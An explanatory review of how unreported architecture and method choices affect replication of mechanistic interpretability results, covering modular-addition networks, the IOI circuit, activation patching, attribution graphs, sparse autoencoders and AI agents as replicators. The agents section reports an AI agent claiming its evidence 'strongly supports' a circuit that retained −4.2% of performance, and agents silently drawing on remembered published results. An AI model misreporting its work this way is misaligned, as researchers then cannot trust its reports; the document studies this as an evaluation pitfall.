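# How Unreported Architecture Choices Affect the Replication of Mechanistic Interpretability Findings

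## What is being replicated, and which model details can go missing

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its weights, which are learned in training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values those weights produce for a given input. A typical finding is that a few parts of one trained model do a particular job together. The finding replicates if someone else repeats the work and gets the same result. Whether they do depends partly on how fully the original paper describes the model, because two networks that fit the same one-line description can work differently inside.

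A clear example comes from modular addition, where a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), trained a one-layer transformer on this task (transformers are the kind of network behind current language models). They found that the network places the numbers around a circle, like a clock face, and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), also trained one-layer transformers on modular addition. Some of theirs learned the same method, called the "Clock". Others averaged the two numbers' points on the circle and got the answer from the position of the midpoint, a method the team named "Pizza".

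The first Pizza networks had attention fixed to weight both inputs equally, whereas the Clock networks learned where to attend. Width also mattered, since after several tries Zhong and colleagues got a Pizza from a network with learned attention and a width of 1,024 instead of 128. All of these networks are one-layer transformers with the same activation function, so a reader given only that description could not tell which one to build.

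### One token's path through a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. As an example, we can follow the last token, "to", of the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI.

The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "to" starts the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Rebuilding this step requires the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the vocabulary and the model's width (the length of each vector).

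So far the vector for "to" is the same wherever the word appears in the sentence, so the model also needs a positional scheme to represent token order. GPT-2 small adds a second vector for each position. Other models rotate vectors, penalize distance or use nothing, and a paper may barely mention the choice. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) mentions only in a footnote that models in the study use "a slightly unusual positional mechanism".

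Attention comes next, and it is the only step that moves information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer. Each head uses three matrices of its own to turn the stream into queries, keys and values. It then compares the query at position i with the key at each position j:

a(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the head, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values by these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), therefore split a head into a query-key part, which determines which tokens it reads from, and an output-value part, which determines what it writes. A paper has to state the number of heads, their dimension and the mask,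 which determines whether a token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Tokens can draw on later ones in the networks Zhong and colleagues trained, but not in GPT-2. Newer designs have more details to report. Llama 3 shares keys and values among groups of heads (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), and DeepSeek-V3 uses another variant.

The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position by itself. One matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function σ acts on each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and a second matrix shrinks it back:

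MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Model designers choose the hidden width, the function σ and whether to include the bias terms b. Some newer models also add a gate, or split the layer into "experts", only a few of which act on a given token.

Transformers also use normalization, which rescales activations to keep training stable. Early transformers rescaled each block's output, while current ones rescale its input. GPT-2 small uses LayerNorm, Llama 2 uses the simpler RMSNorm, and both teams' modular-addition networks had no normalization. Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations because, for any fixed input, it is close to a linear map that neighbouring weights can absorb. This simplifies the derivation, but anyone rebuilding the network still needs to know how it was normalized.

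After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at "to" into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those into probabilities. Models differ in whether this matrix reuses the embedding weights (researchers then call the two "tied") and in whether a final normalization comes first, as it does in GPT-2. Since heads and MLPs only ever add to the stream, its last state is a plain sum:

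final stream = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

Apart from that final normalization, the logits are also a sum, so a researcher can ask how much a particular head contributed to the answer "Mary".

### Features, circuits and two running examples

Published findings mostly concern features or circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature change the associated behaviour. They warn that a direction that meets this requirement may be only one of several representations of the same concept, so two teams could find different directions and both be right. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour.

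*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigated how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other is enough to solve the task. The much-studied circuit described in the paper roughly follows these steps. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", signal the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring that signal to the final token and steer attention away from John. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Including supporting types, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into 7 classes.

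The other running example is the induction head, one of the supporting types. When a text contains token A followed by token B and A later appears again, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, records at B's position that the preceding token was A. At the second A, the later head matches A to that information, attends to B and copies it. One layer is not enough because a head scores B using only the contents of the two positions involved, and without an earlier head, B's position contains no information about the token before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal version with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs.

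Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence of tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must raise that token's logit. Anyone with access to a model's activations can run this test without knowing how the model was made. It is harder to determine what the head is for. Wang and colleagues found two heads in the IOI circuit that pass the test, but their output in that circuit marks the position of the first "John" and the fact that the name is repeated. A claim that a model has induction heads should therefore replicate more easily than a claim about their purpose.

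Attention heads are convenient units of analysis, but possibly the wrong ones. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. They argue that neurons, heads and layers are poor units for the first step, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. A finding stated in terms of heads also depends on how many heads the designer chose to give the model.

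### Ablation and patching

One way researchers show that a component matters is ablation, which removes or replaces its output. Wang and colleagues tried setting outputs to zero, found the results noisy, and switched to mean ablation, which substitutes a component's average output over other sentences. They took their averages from sentences with three different names, which kept the grammar but removed the clue to the answer. They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 over the task's sentences in the full model. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, 87% of that difference remained.

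When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads, the score fell by only 5% because backup heads, which normally do something else, took over the copying. They suspect that dropout, the practice of randomly switching units off during training, causes this, but they did not test it. If they are right, a training setting that is invisible in the finished model affects ablation results.

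Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. For IOI the second might read "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer.
2. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the other prompt, overwriting one activation with the saved value.
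4. See how far the logits move, and repeat for every component of interest.

Two teams could patch the same model in opposite directions and identify different components. Denoising puts activations from the clean prompt into a run on the altered one, and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse and tests whether the component is necessary. If the behaviour depends on a component that needs input from both of two earlier ones, restoring only one of them has no effect, while corrupting either breaks the behaviour. If input from one is enough, as with backup heads, restoring either is sufficient, but corrupting only one leaves the behaviour intact.

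Patching one site at a time also misses some interactions between sites, and how many it misses depends on the architecture. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses idealised cases in which two or more sites in a network jointly affect the output through a cubic polynomial. When the connection between them is affine (linear plus a constant), single-site patching misses 30.0% of the possible terms with two sites and 71.4% with five. For two sites, a cubic in x and y has ten terms, and three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) vanish whenever one variable stays at its baseline of zero, as it always does if only one site changes. Normalization, softmax and gates on the connection each alter which interactions go undetected, so an architectural choice can change the measurement as well as the mechanism.

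### Four ways to repeat a finding

"Replication" covers several activities. A rerun repeats a study with the original weights and code. A reimplementation uses the original weights with new code. Retraining means training a new model from the published description and looking for the same finding in it. A transfer test looks for the finding in a deliberately different model.

Tom Lieberum ran a transfer test of the induction-head paper by applying its behavioural definition to public models, and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that a few heads again affected the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names. The Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues trained are close to a retraining of Nanda's, but they use a prime of 59 instead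 of 113 and train on 80% of all number pairs instead of 30%. Their frozen-attention networks are effectively a transfer test.

Missing details hurt some of these activities more than others. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets much of the architecture with them, and the configuration file and model code that normally come with a release supply most of the rest.

| Choice | Does the weight file alone reveal it? | Where else to find it |
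|---|---|---|
| Width, number of layers, MLP size | Yes, from the shapes of the matrices | |
| Number of heads | Often not: a 128-by-128 query matrix fits 4 heads of 32 or 8 heads of 16 | Configuration file |
| Positional scheme | Only if the model learned a vector for each position | Configuration file or model code |
| Normalization | In part: the learned scales show, their placement may not | Model code |
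| Activation function, mask | No | Configuration file or model code |
| Initial weights, seed, data order, dropout, optimizer | No | The paper, training code or early checkpoints |

For a rerun or a reimplementation, a detail missing from the paper is mostly a nuisance, because researchers can check it in the downloaded model. Someone retraining the model has to guess each unstated choice. In a transfer test, researchers who don't know exactly what the first model was can't say how the second one differs.

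Replications also fail for reasons unrelated to missing model details. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that reran interpretability analyses by other AI agents. Many attempts failed because of missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape in attention-head code. In one case, the agent found an overlapping circuit but a logit correlation of 0.72 instead of the original 0.66, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs.

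### Instances and populations

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, calls what a study examines a *model instance*, which is a system with a particular architecture A, set of initial parameters θ and training dataset D. Changing any of these gives a different instance. Papers that make claims about "transformers" are generalizing from a sample of instances, often only one, to an undefined population. The sample isn't random either, because developers build and release models for their own scientific or commercial reasons. The definition omits the optimizer and its settings. Read literally, it would count two runs that differ only in those as the same instance, but they should be included when the goal is to retrain a model.

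Two instances of a model can have the same circuit even if its heads are numbered differently, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. "Head 9 of layer 9" need not carry over even to a second run that differs only in its seed. Trott suggests five things that might carry over: a component's function, the point in training at which it appears, its depth in the network, its relations to other components, and its region of weight space. Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes. The heads appeared at nearly the same time, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their layer varied a good deal more. The analysis needed only a laptop and no retraining, because the various seeds and their checkpoints were already public.

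Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same mechanism also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that neurons in both kinds of network carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite low-level differences.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

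It takes different evidence to show that an architecture choice matters, that papers leave it out, and that the omission caused a replication to fail. An experiment can show that a choice matters by changing it while everything else stays fixed and checking whether the finding changes. Showing that papers leave it out requires reading their appendices and code as well as the main text. Blaming a failure on the omission requires a failed attempt that guessed the missing setting wrong and, ideally, a second attempt that succeeds once someone corrects the guess.

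An unreported choice can be harmless. Zhong and colleagues replaced their activation function, ReLU, with another common one, GELU, and got very similar results, so a paper on their task that omitted the activation function would be incomplete but not very misleading. The attention pattern did matter a great deal, but both teams reported the kind of attention they used, and no replication failed. The modular-addition case therefore supports the claim that a choice matters, but not that it goes unreported or that the omission makes replications fail.

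Chance makes the cause of a failed replication especially hard to identify. The 1,024-wide network with ordinary attention learned the Pizza only after several tries with the same settings. A researcher who trained such a network once and didn't find the Pizza might well suspect that the paper had left something out, when they only needed to try another seed.

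## Published attempts to reproduce interpretability results

Researchers who have repeated well-known interpretability studies attribute the mismatches they found to many causes, including badly filtered datasets, bugs, prompt wording and the settings of the interpretability method. None of the replicators discussed below blames an architecture detail that the original paper left out. In the two closest cases, one paper did not state at which token positions its authors had changed a model's attention, and Anthropic, the source of several of the most influential findings, does not publish its models' architecture.

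Published reproduction attempts are weaker evidence about the effects of architecture than they seem, because few could have exposed an unreported architecture choice. Most replicators either reused the original weights or deliberately moved to a different model. Hardly anyone retrained a network from its published description, when unreported choices matter most. The main exception is a dispute over how small networks learn group operations, in which rival teams trained their own networks.

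### Attribution graphs on open models

In 2025 Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs, diagrams of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's answer. To draw one, researchers first train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final logits. "Error nodes" in the graph represent whatever the transcoder did not reproduce. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in ten case studies, on behaviours such as multi-step reasoning and planning.

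Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun those studies, because the company has not released Haiku's weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, instead rebuilt the method for open models. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship wrote the Circuit Tracer library, which works on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and Goodfire made its own implementation for GPT-2. All of these models differ from Haiku, so this work tested transfer to other models.

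Many of the original findings carried over. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma first activated features for Texas and then features that promote the word "Austin", although other paths in the graph ran directly from Dallas to Austin. The Llama model had features that track where a clause ends, and changing them changed how the model continued an ambiguous sentence. The behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's, which the team attributes to the small size of the models. Many graphs had so many error nodes that the researchers couldn't trace the important circuits.

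The clearest mismatch concerns addition. Other researchers had presented evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task showed features that work like entries in a lookup table, each responding to particular combinations of inputs, and no helix. Lindsey and colleagues blame the transcoder, whose training rewards it for preserving information but not geometry. They also point out that a graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds in general.

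Lindsey and Ameisen also co-wrote the original papers, so this check was not fully independent, although EleutherAI developed its library separately. The write-up uses both "3.1 1B" and "3.2 1B" for the same Llama model. Readers can tell that "3.2 1B" is correct because Meta released a model of that size only in the 3.2 series, but they would have had no way to tell which name was right if the model had been private.

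### The greater-than circuit through a different tool

Goodfire's work on GPT-2 is a cleaner test because Goodfire studied the same model as earlier researchers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) investigated how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. They found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

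Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines the same task with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to their own layer and all later ones. The team trained one with 589,824 features, or 49,152 for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. They built an attribution graph for the 1711 sentence alone and selected its most influential features. Then they varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and measured which answers each feature promoted.

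Some of the features favoured larger numbers, as Hanna and colleagues would have predicted, but others did not fit that prediction. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could push the model towards 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires. A parity feature responded to odd starting years by promoting even answers, and it ranked sixth of 146 features in its influence on the answer "20".

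Architecture cannot explain any of this, since both teams analysed the same weights. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt let in some irrelevant ones, whereas Hanna and colleagues had combined statistics from many prompts. The measure of what a feature promotes may also be unsuitable, because researchers developed it for ordinary transformer components, while a transcoder feature adds a vector at each of several layers. Lindsey and colleagues add that training a transcoder to be sparse probably favours narrow features. Goodfire did not repeat the selection with many prompts, the obvious test of the first explanation.

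### Facts against copying

*Competition of Mechanisms* by Ortu and colleagues (2024) is unusual in having two published re-examinations. It concerns prompts that contradict something a model learned in training, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small nearly always copies the false answer, "Google", from the prompt instead of recalling the true one, "Apple". Ortu and colleagues concluded that attention influences this outcome more than the MLPs do, and that a few specialised heads matter most. Multiplying two late heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to about 50%. They reported similar patterns in Pythia 6.9B.

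Both re-examinations come from the University of Amsterdam and share an author, so they are not wholly independent of each other. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) started from the released code, which was spread across several branches and contained errors that changed the results. After they fixed it, the main findings held on both models. The exception was the original paper's claim that Pythia holds factual information at the position of the sentence's subject. The new results do not support this claim, and the replicators think the original results do not either.

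More seriously, the dataset included prompts that should have been filtered out. Ortu and colleagues stated that they kept only prompts the model completes correctly when nothing contradicts the fact. Dotsinski and colleagues found that, of the 10,000 prompts for each model, this was true of 9,137 for Pythia but only 5,179 for GPT-2 small. They built new, properly filtered datasets before repeating the experiments.

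*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the original datasets unchanged and repeated the original description of the filtering. Most of its reruns also matched the original results. A rerun can therefore succeed while repeating a mistake in the original code or data.

Campregher and colleagues noticed that 62% of the prompts used for GPT-2 contain the right answer in the subject, as a prompt about "Microsoft Office 2007" does. With the attention of the two heads multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the fact in 71% of those prompts but in only 23% of the others. Much of the apparent factual recall may therefore have been copying from the subject.

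They then put true statements in the prompts instead of false ones. Strengthening the heads tenfold reduced GPT-2's share of correct answers to below 70%, though it should have done no harm if the heads specifically resisted falsehoods. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true. The replication supported Ortu and colleagues' measurements more than their explanation of what the heads do.

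The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. Dotsinski and colleagues swapped the opening word "Redefine" for others, and in a separate experiment turned the second sentence into a question. For GPT-2 small, the share of factual answers, among prompts where the model gave either the fact or the falsehood, was:

| Prompt | Heads unchanged | Attention of two heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Redefine" (original) | 5% | 46% |
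| Opens with "Review" | 2% | 31% |
| Opens with "Validate" | 6% | 50% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 50% | 94% |

Asking a question had about as much effect as changing the heads. The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks, because after the change GPT-2 gave neither answer on more than 1,300 of the 4,329 question prompts.

Dotsinski and colleagues also tested whether the findings transferred to Llama 3.1 8B, where they found few specialised heads. Only one head strongly favoured the false word. Switching it off, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may spread the work over more heads. Or the measurement may have missed the relevant heads, because it relies on the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states directly into logits and may be unreliable in larger models.

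Llama differs from GPT-2 in size, training data and several architecture choices, including the sharing of keys and values among heads. The result gives reason to suspect that architecture matters, but it doesn't show which choice is responsible. Meta has published Llama's design, so this is not a case of unreported architecture.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) strengthened fact-supporting heads in Pythia 1.4B but never got the share of factual answers above 20%, far below Ortu and colleagues' 50%. Campregher and colleagues noticed that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's paper does not specify whether the change applied to attention at every position or only at the false word. They infer from the gap between the results that it applied at every position. This is plausible, but they did not test both versions on the same model, and the two studies also used different models and datasets. The missing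 detail concerns the intervention rather than the network.

### Dictionary learning

Much of Anthropic's interpretability work relies on dictionary learning with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Researchers usually have another language model label each feature based on texts that activate it. They can also steer the original model by setting a feature to a high value, then observe how the output changes.

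Anthropic's first major paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), published in 2023, studied a one-layer model. Within weeks, Neel Nanda published an open replication on another small model and broadly confirmed the paper's findings. The 2024 sequel, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs with up to about 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When the researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum value, Claude's answer about the best way to a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to walking across the bridge.

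Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the two main claims of the earlier work on Sonnet, that SAE features are interpretable and that they can steer a model. They had no access to Sonnet, so they used Llama 3.1 8B with open SAEs. Basic feature extraction and steering both worked, but steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that the method produces compelling demonstrations in selected cases but is not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

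It is unclear what this implies about the original study. Steering may be just as fragile in Sonnet, even if Anthropic's best examples don't show it. Llama may instead be harder to steer, or the open SAEs may be worse than Anthropic's. Ronge and colleagues had to assume that different models learn similar features, because they could not test this without access to Sonnet's internals.

Poor labels are another possible reason for disappointing steering results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) re-examined a benchmark on which SAEs had done badly, using a different method of labelling features from the one used for Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring them. With the new labels, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. Much of the earlier poor performance was therefore due to how the features had been labelled. This shows that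 the effects of a tool's settings can easily be mistaken for a property of the model, though it does not show that labels also caused the fragility Ronge and colleagues saw.

### What Anthropic does not disclose

Anthropic has not released the weights or an architectural specification of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone retraining the model used for the attribution graphs would have to guess its number of layers and heads, positional scheme, normalization and many other details, and would also need Anthropic's training data. Even a laboratory that could afford retraining therefore cannot do it, so outsiders can attempt replication only through transfer tests.

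*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeats part of an Anthropic study of "emotion vectors", directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to emotions such as fear or contentment. It includes an unusually careful list of the details missing from the original paper. Hong used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and matched the original scale of 171 emotions and 205,200 short stories. The original paper doesn't give Claude's parameter count, layer count or width, but it places the analyzed layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so Hong chose layer 21 of Llama's 32. Reporting relative depth lets researchers test whether a finding transfers to another model even when the original architecture is secret.

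Hong also lists six details missing from Anthropic's description of its method. Anthropic's paper doesn't specify the exact tokens to which it added the emotion vectors, and it identifies the layers only as the "same middle layers". Two other gaps concern the Elo ratings, which rank activities based on a model's choices between pairs of them. Hong filled each gap with a reasonable default.

By Hong's count, 9 of 11 checks passed. The vectors detected emotions that a text implied without naming, and they predicted which activities the model preferred. The conspicuous failure was in steering. In Claude, emotions that were associated with a preference for an activity also increased that preference when the researchers added them (a correlation of 0.85). In Llama, the correlation was stronger but negative (−0.96). The effects in Llama were also tiny. Adding contentment lowered the average rating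 of the steered activities by 4.6 points, whereas adding bliss to Claude raised it by 212.

Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's behaviour, arguing that positive emotions make the model score unsafe activities so much lower that the average falls. This may be right, but the replication both changed the model and chose defaults for six unreported details, so those details could also have caused the reversal. Hong acknowledges that steering at one layer instead of several could affect the size of the effect. Undisclosed information is harder to rule out as a cause here than in any of the other cases. One test would be to vary the six defaults on Llama and see whether the sign of the effect ever changes.

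The same report shows how easily a replicator's own bug could be mistaken for a failed replication. One check counted how many of the 171 emotion vectors promote their own name as an output word, with a pass mark of 20. An early version found only 9 because the code searched for names such as "excited" without the space that normally precedes a word in Llama's vocabulary. The count rose to 57 once Hong allowed for both forms.

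### Organized replication

Most of these attempts came from individuals or small teams, often students, and some researchers want a more systematic effort. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, zroe1 complains that several well-received AI safety papers are hard to replicate. According to zroe1, one was "mostly false" and got good statistics only because of a very specific evaluation setup. zroe1 estimates that a junior researcher needs 10 to 25 hours to check how solid a paper is, and that about $200,000 a year would pay for a small team to check most of the important ones. The post does not name the papers, so it is unclear whether any concern interpretability, and the only cause it gives is the evaluation setup, not architecture.

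Second Look Research ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. Its fellows found that some code was incomplete or had never been released, and that some settings in the code differed from those in the paper. These mismatched settings resemble unreported choices, since a reader who followed the paper would build the wrong experiment. However, the results the group has highlighted concern what models write in their reasoning and how they use filler tokens, not features or circuits. One is that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for the newer GPT-5.5.

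### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could greatly reduce the effort of replication. *The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, an agent that runs a project's code as well as reading the write-up, and tests it on 30 research outputs. Only ten were human-written repositories accompanying research projects. AI agents produced the other twenty, ten by trying to replicate established results such as the IOI circuit and ten by working on open questions.

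Over 90% of the 30 outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, mostly in executing the code. The standard was strict, because MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. Code could also fail the execution checks for duplicating other code or not serving the project's goal, so a project could fail even if every number in it was right. Human judges agreed with the agent about duplication in only 30–40% of cases. The human-written repositories did fairly well on average, passing 79% of checks, compared with 75–76% for the agents' work.

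Three of the paper's own authors served as judges, with one assigned to each project. They found 87 issues, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of those and 51 more that the judges had missed. When the agent could read a project but not run its code, its agreement with the judges fell from above 80% to about 45% on average. The judges took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agent usually took less than half an hour for an AI-generated project and about an hour for a human-written repository.

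It found mundane problems in human-written repositories. One repository, on removing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open because of an unclosed bracket. All the failures to extend a finding or method to a new setting occurred in human-written repositories, partly because their demonstration code was often tailored to particular architectures.

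MechEvalAgent could not reproduce a logit correlation in one of the AI-generated projects because the original agent had not reported that it used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset.

These results can't show how common any problem is across the field, because they come from only ten repositories, which the team picked itself. The test also wasn't designed to measure how often papers leave out model details, because MechEvalAgent works from the code, which normally identifies the model.

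Another problem with the agents' replications is that the agents may already know the answers. In the IOI project, an agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the expected circuit, although that circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, compared with 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit. *The Story is Not the Science* suggests that the agent may have relied on its memory of the published result.

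In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and had it work out by experiment what each component does. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well. But when they asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, it listed heads by layer and number, along with their roles, without running any experiments. The agent may therefore have recalled some of the published findings. A reader of its output could easily have missed this, because during the analysis it had never mentioned recognising the task and had mostly avoided the original paper's terminology.

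Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results that the agent received. Its accuracy barely changed at first but dropped sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so the agent must have been using the results to some extent, not just its memory. Still, an agent that remembers a circuit can fill gaps in a paper's description without detecting them, which means its success doesn't prove that the description was complete.

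Published findings are sometimes doubtful themselves. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but an agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

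## Models trained on arithmetic and group operations

Small networks that learn arithmetic take little compute to retrain, so modular addition is the best-controlled case of how design choices affect a mechanistic finding. Nearly every network that researchers have analysed closely on this task represents numbers as waves. Other properties vary with attention, width, depth, the way the network combines its two inputs, and the optimizer. Researchers disagree about whether the variants count as different algorithms, and the answer depends mostly on how much detail the description includes.

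In a related dispute, research teams reported different algorithms in networks that learn to combine permutations. The teams studied the same task and architecture, so their disagreement came from the analysis and not from the models.

### The Clock algorithm

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* describes its main network in enough detail to rebuild it. The network reads three tokens, a, b and "=", and predicts a + b modulo 113. It has one layer, a width of 128, four attention heads of dimension 32, 512 ReLU neurons and learned position embeddings. It has no LayerNorm, and its embedding and unembedding matrices are separate. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. They also released their code and checkpoints.

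The network fits its training pairs early but answers new pairs correctly only after around 10,000 epochs, a delay known as grokking. The circuit forms gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, then removes the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. A replicator who trained without any regularization would have no general solution to analyse, and one who stopped at epoch 5,000 would find the circuit unfinished.

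The algorithm uses angles of the form w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and the whole number k is the frequency:

1. The embedding places a on a circle at the angle wa, as the point (cos wa, sin wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these coordinates to get the sum of the two angles: cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
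3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c the logit cos w(a+b−c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

Attention can help with the multiplication because a head scales what it copies by a weight that depends on the inputs. In the main network, two heads help in this way, and the other two seem to amplify the embeddings.

With only one frequency, wrong answers can score almost as well as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines rules it out. The main network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five hurt performance badly. Removing all the other frequencies at once improved it, reducing the loss by 70%.

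Four more networks with the same design but different seeds also used this algorithm, though with different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a simpler network with one hidden layer. It shows that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the one that dominates is the one that starts with the largest magnitude and the best-aligned phases, both of which depend on the random initial weights. A replication with a different seed should therefore find that the network adds angles, but it may not find a particular frequency, such as 14, that the original network used.

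### The Pizza algorithm

The Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues trained with fixed attention cannot use it to multiply, so they work from the midpoint of the two numbers' points on the circle:

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

Its direction gives half the summed angle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. The MLP then has to double the angle. ReLU neurons can do this because they easily produce absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting logit is the Clock's with an extra factor:

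|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running every possible input through the MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues later analyzed the MLP's neurons in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) and concluded that the neurons together approximate an integral.

For example, with p = 59 and k = 1, the Clock gives the correct answer, 30, a logit of 1 for both (10, 20) and (0, 30). In the Pizza, the extra factor reduces this logit to about 0.86 for (10, 20) and 0.03 for (0, 30), because 0 and 30 lie almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint falls near the centre. The correct answer's lead over 31 is therefore 0.0049 for the first pair and only 0.00015 for the second, compared with 0.0057 for either pair in the Clock.

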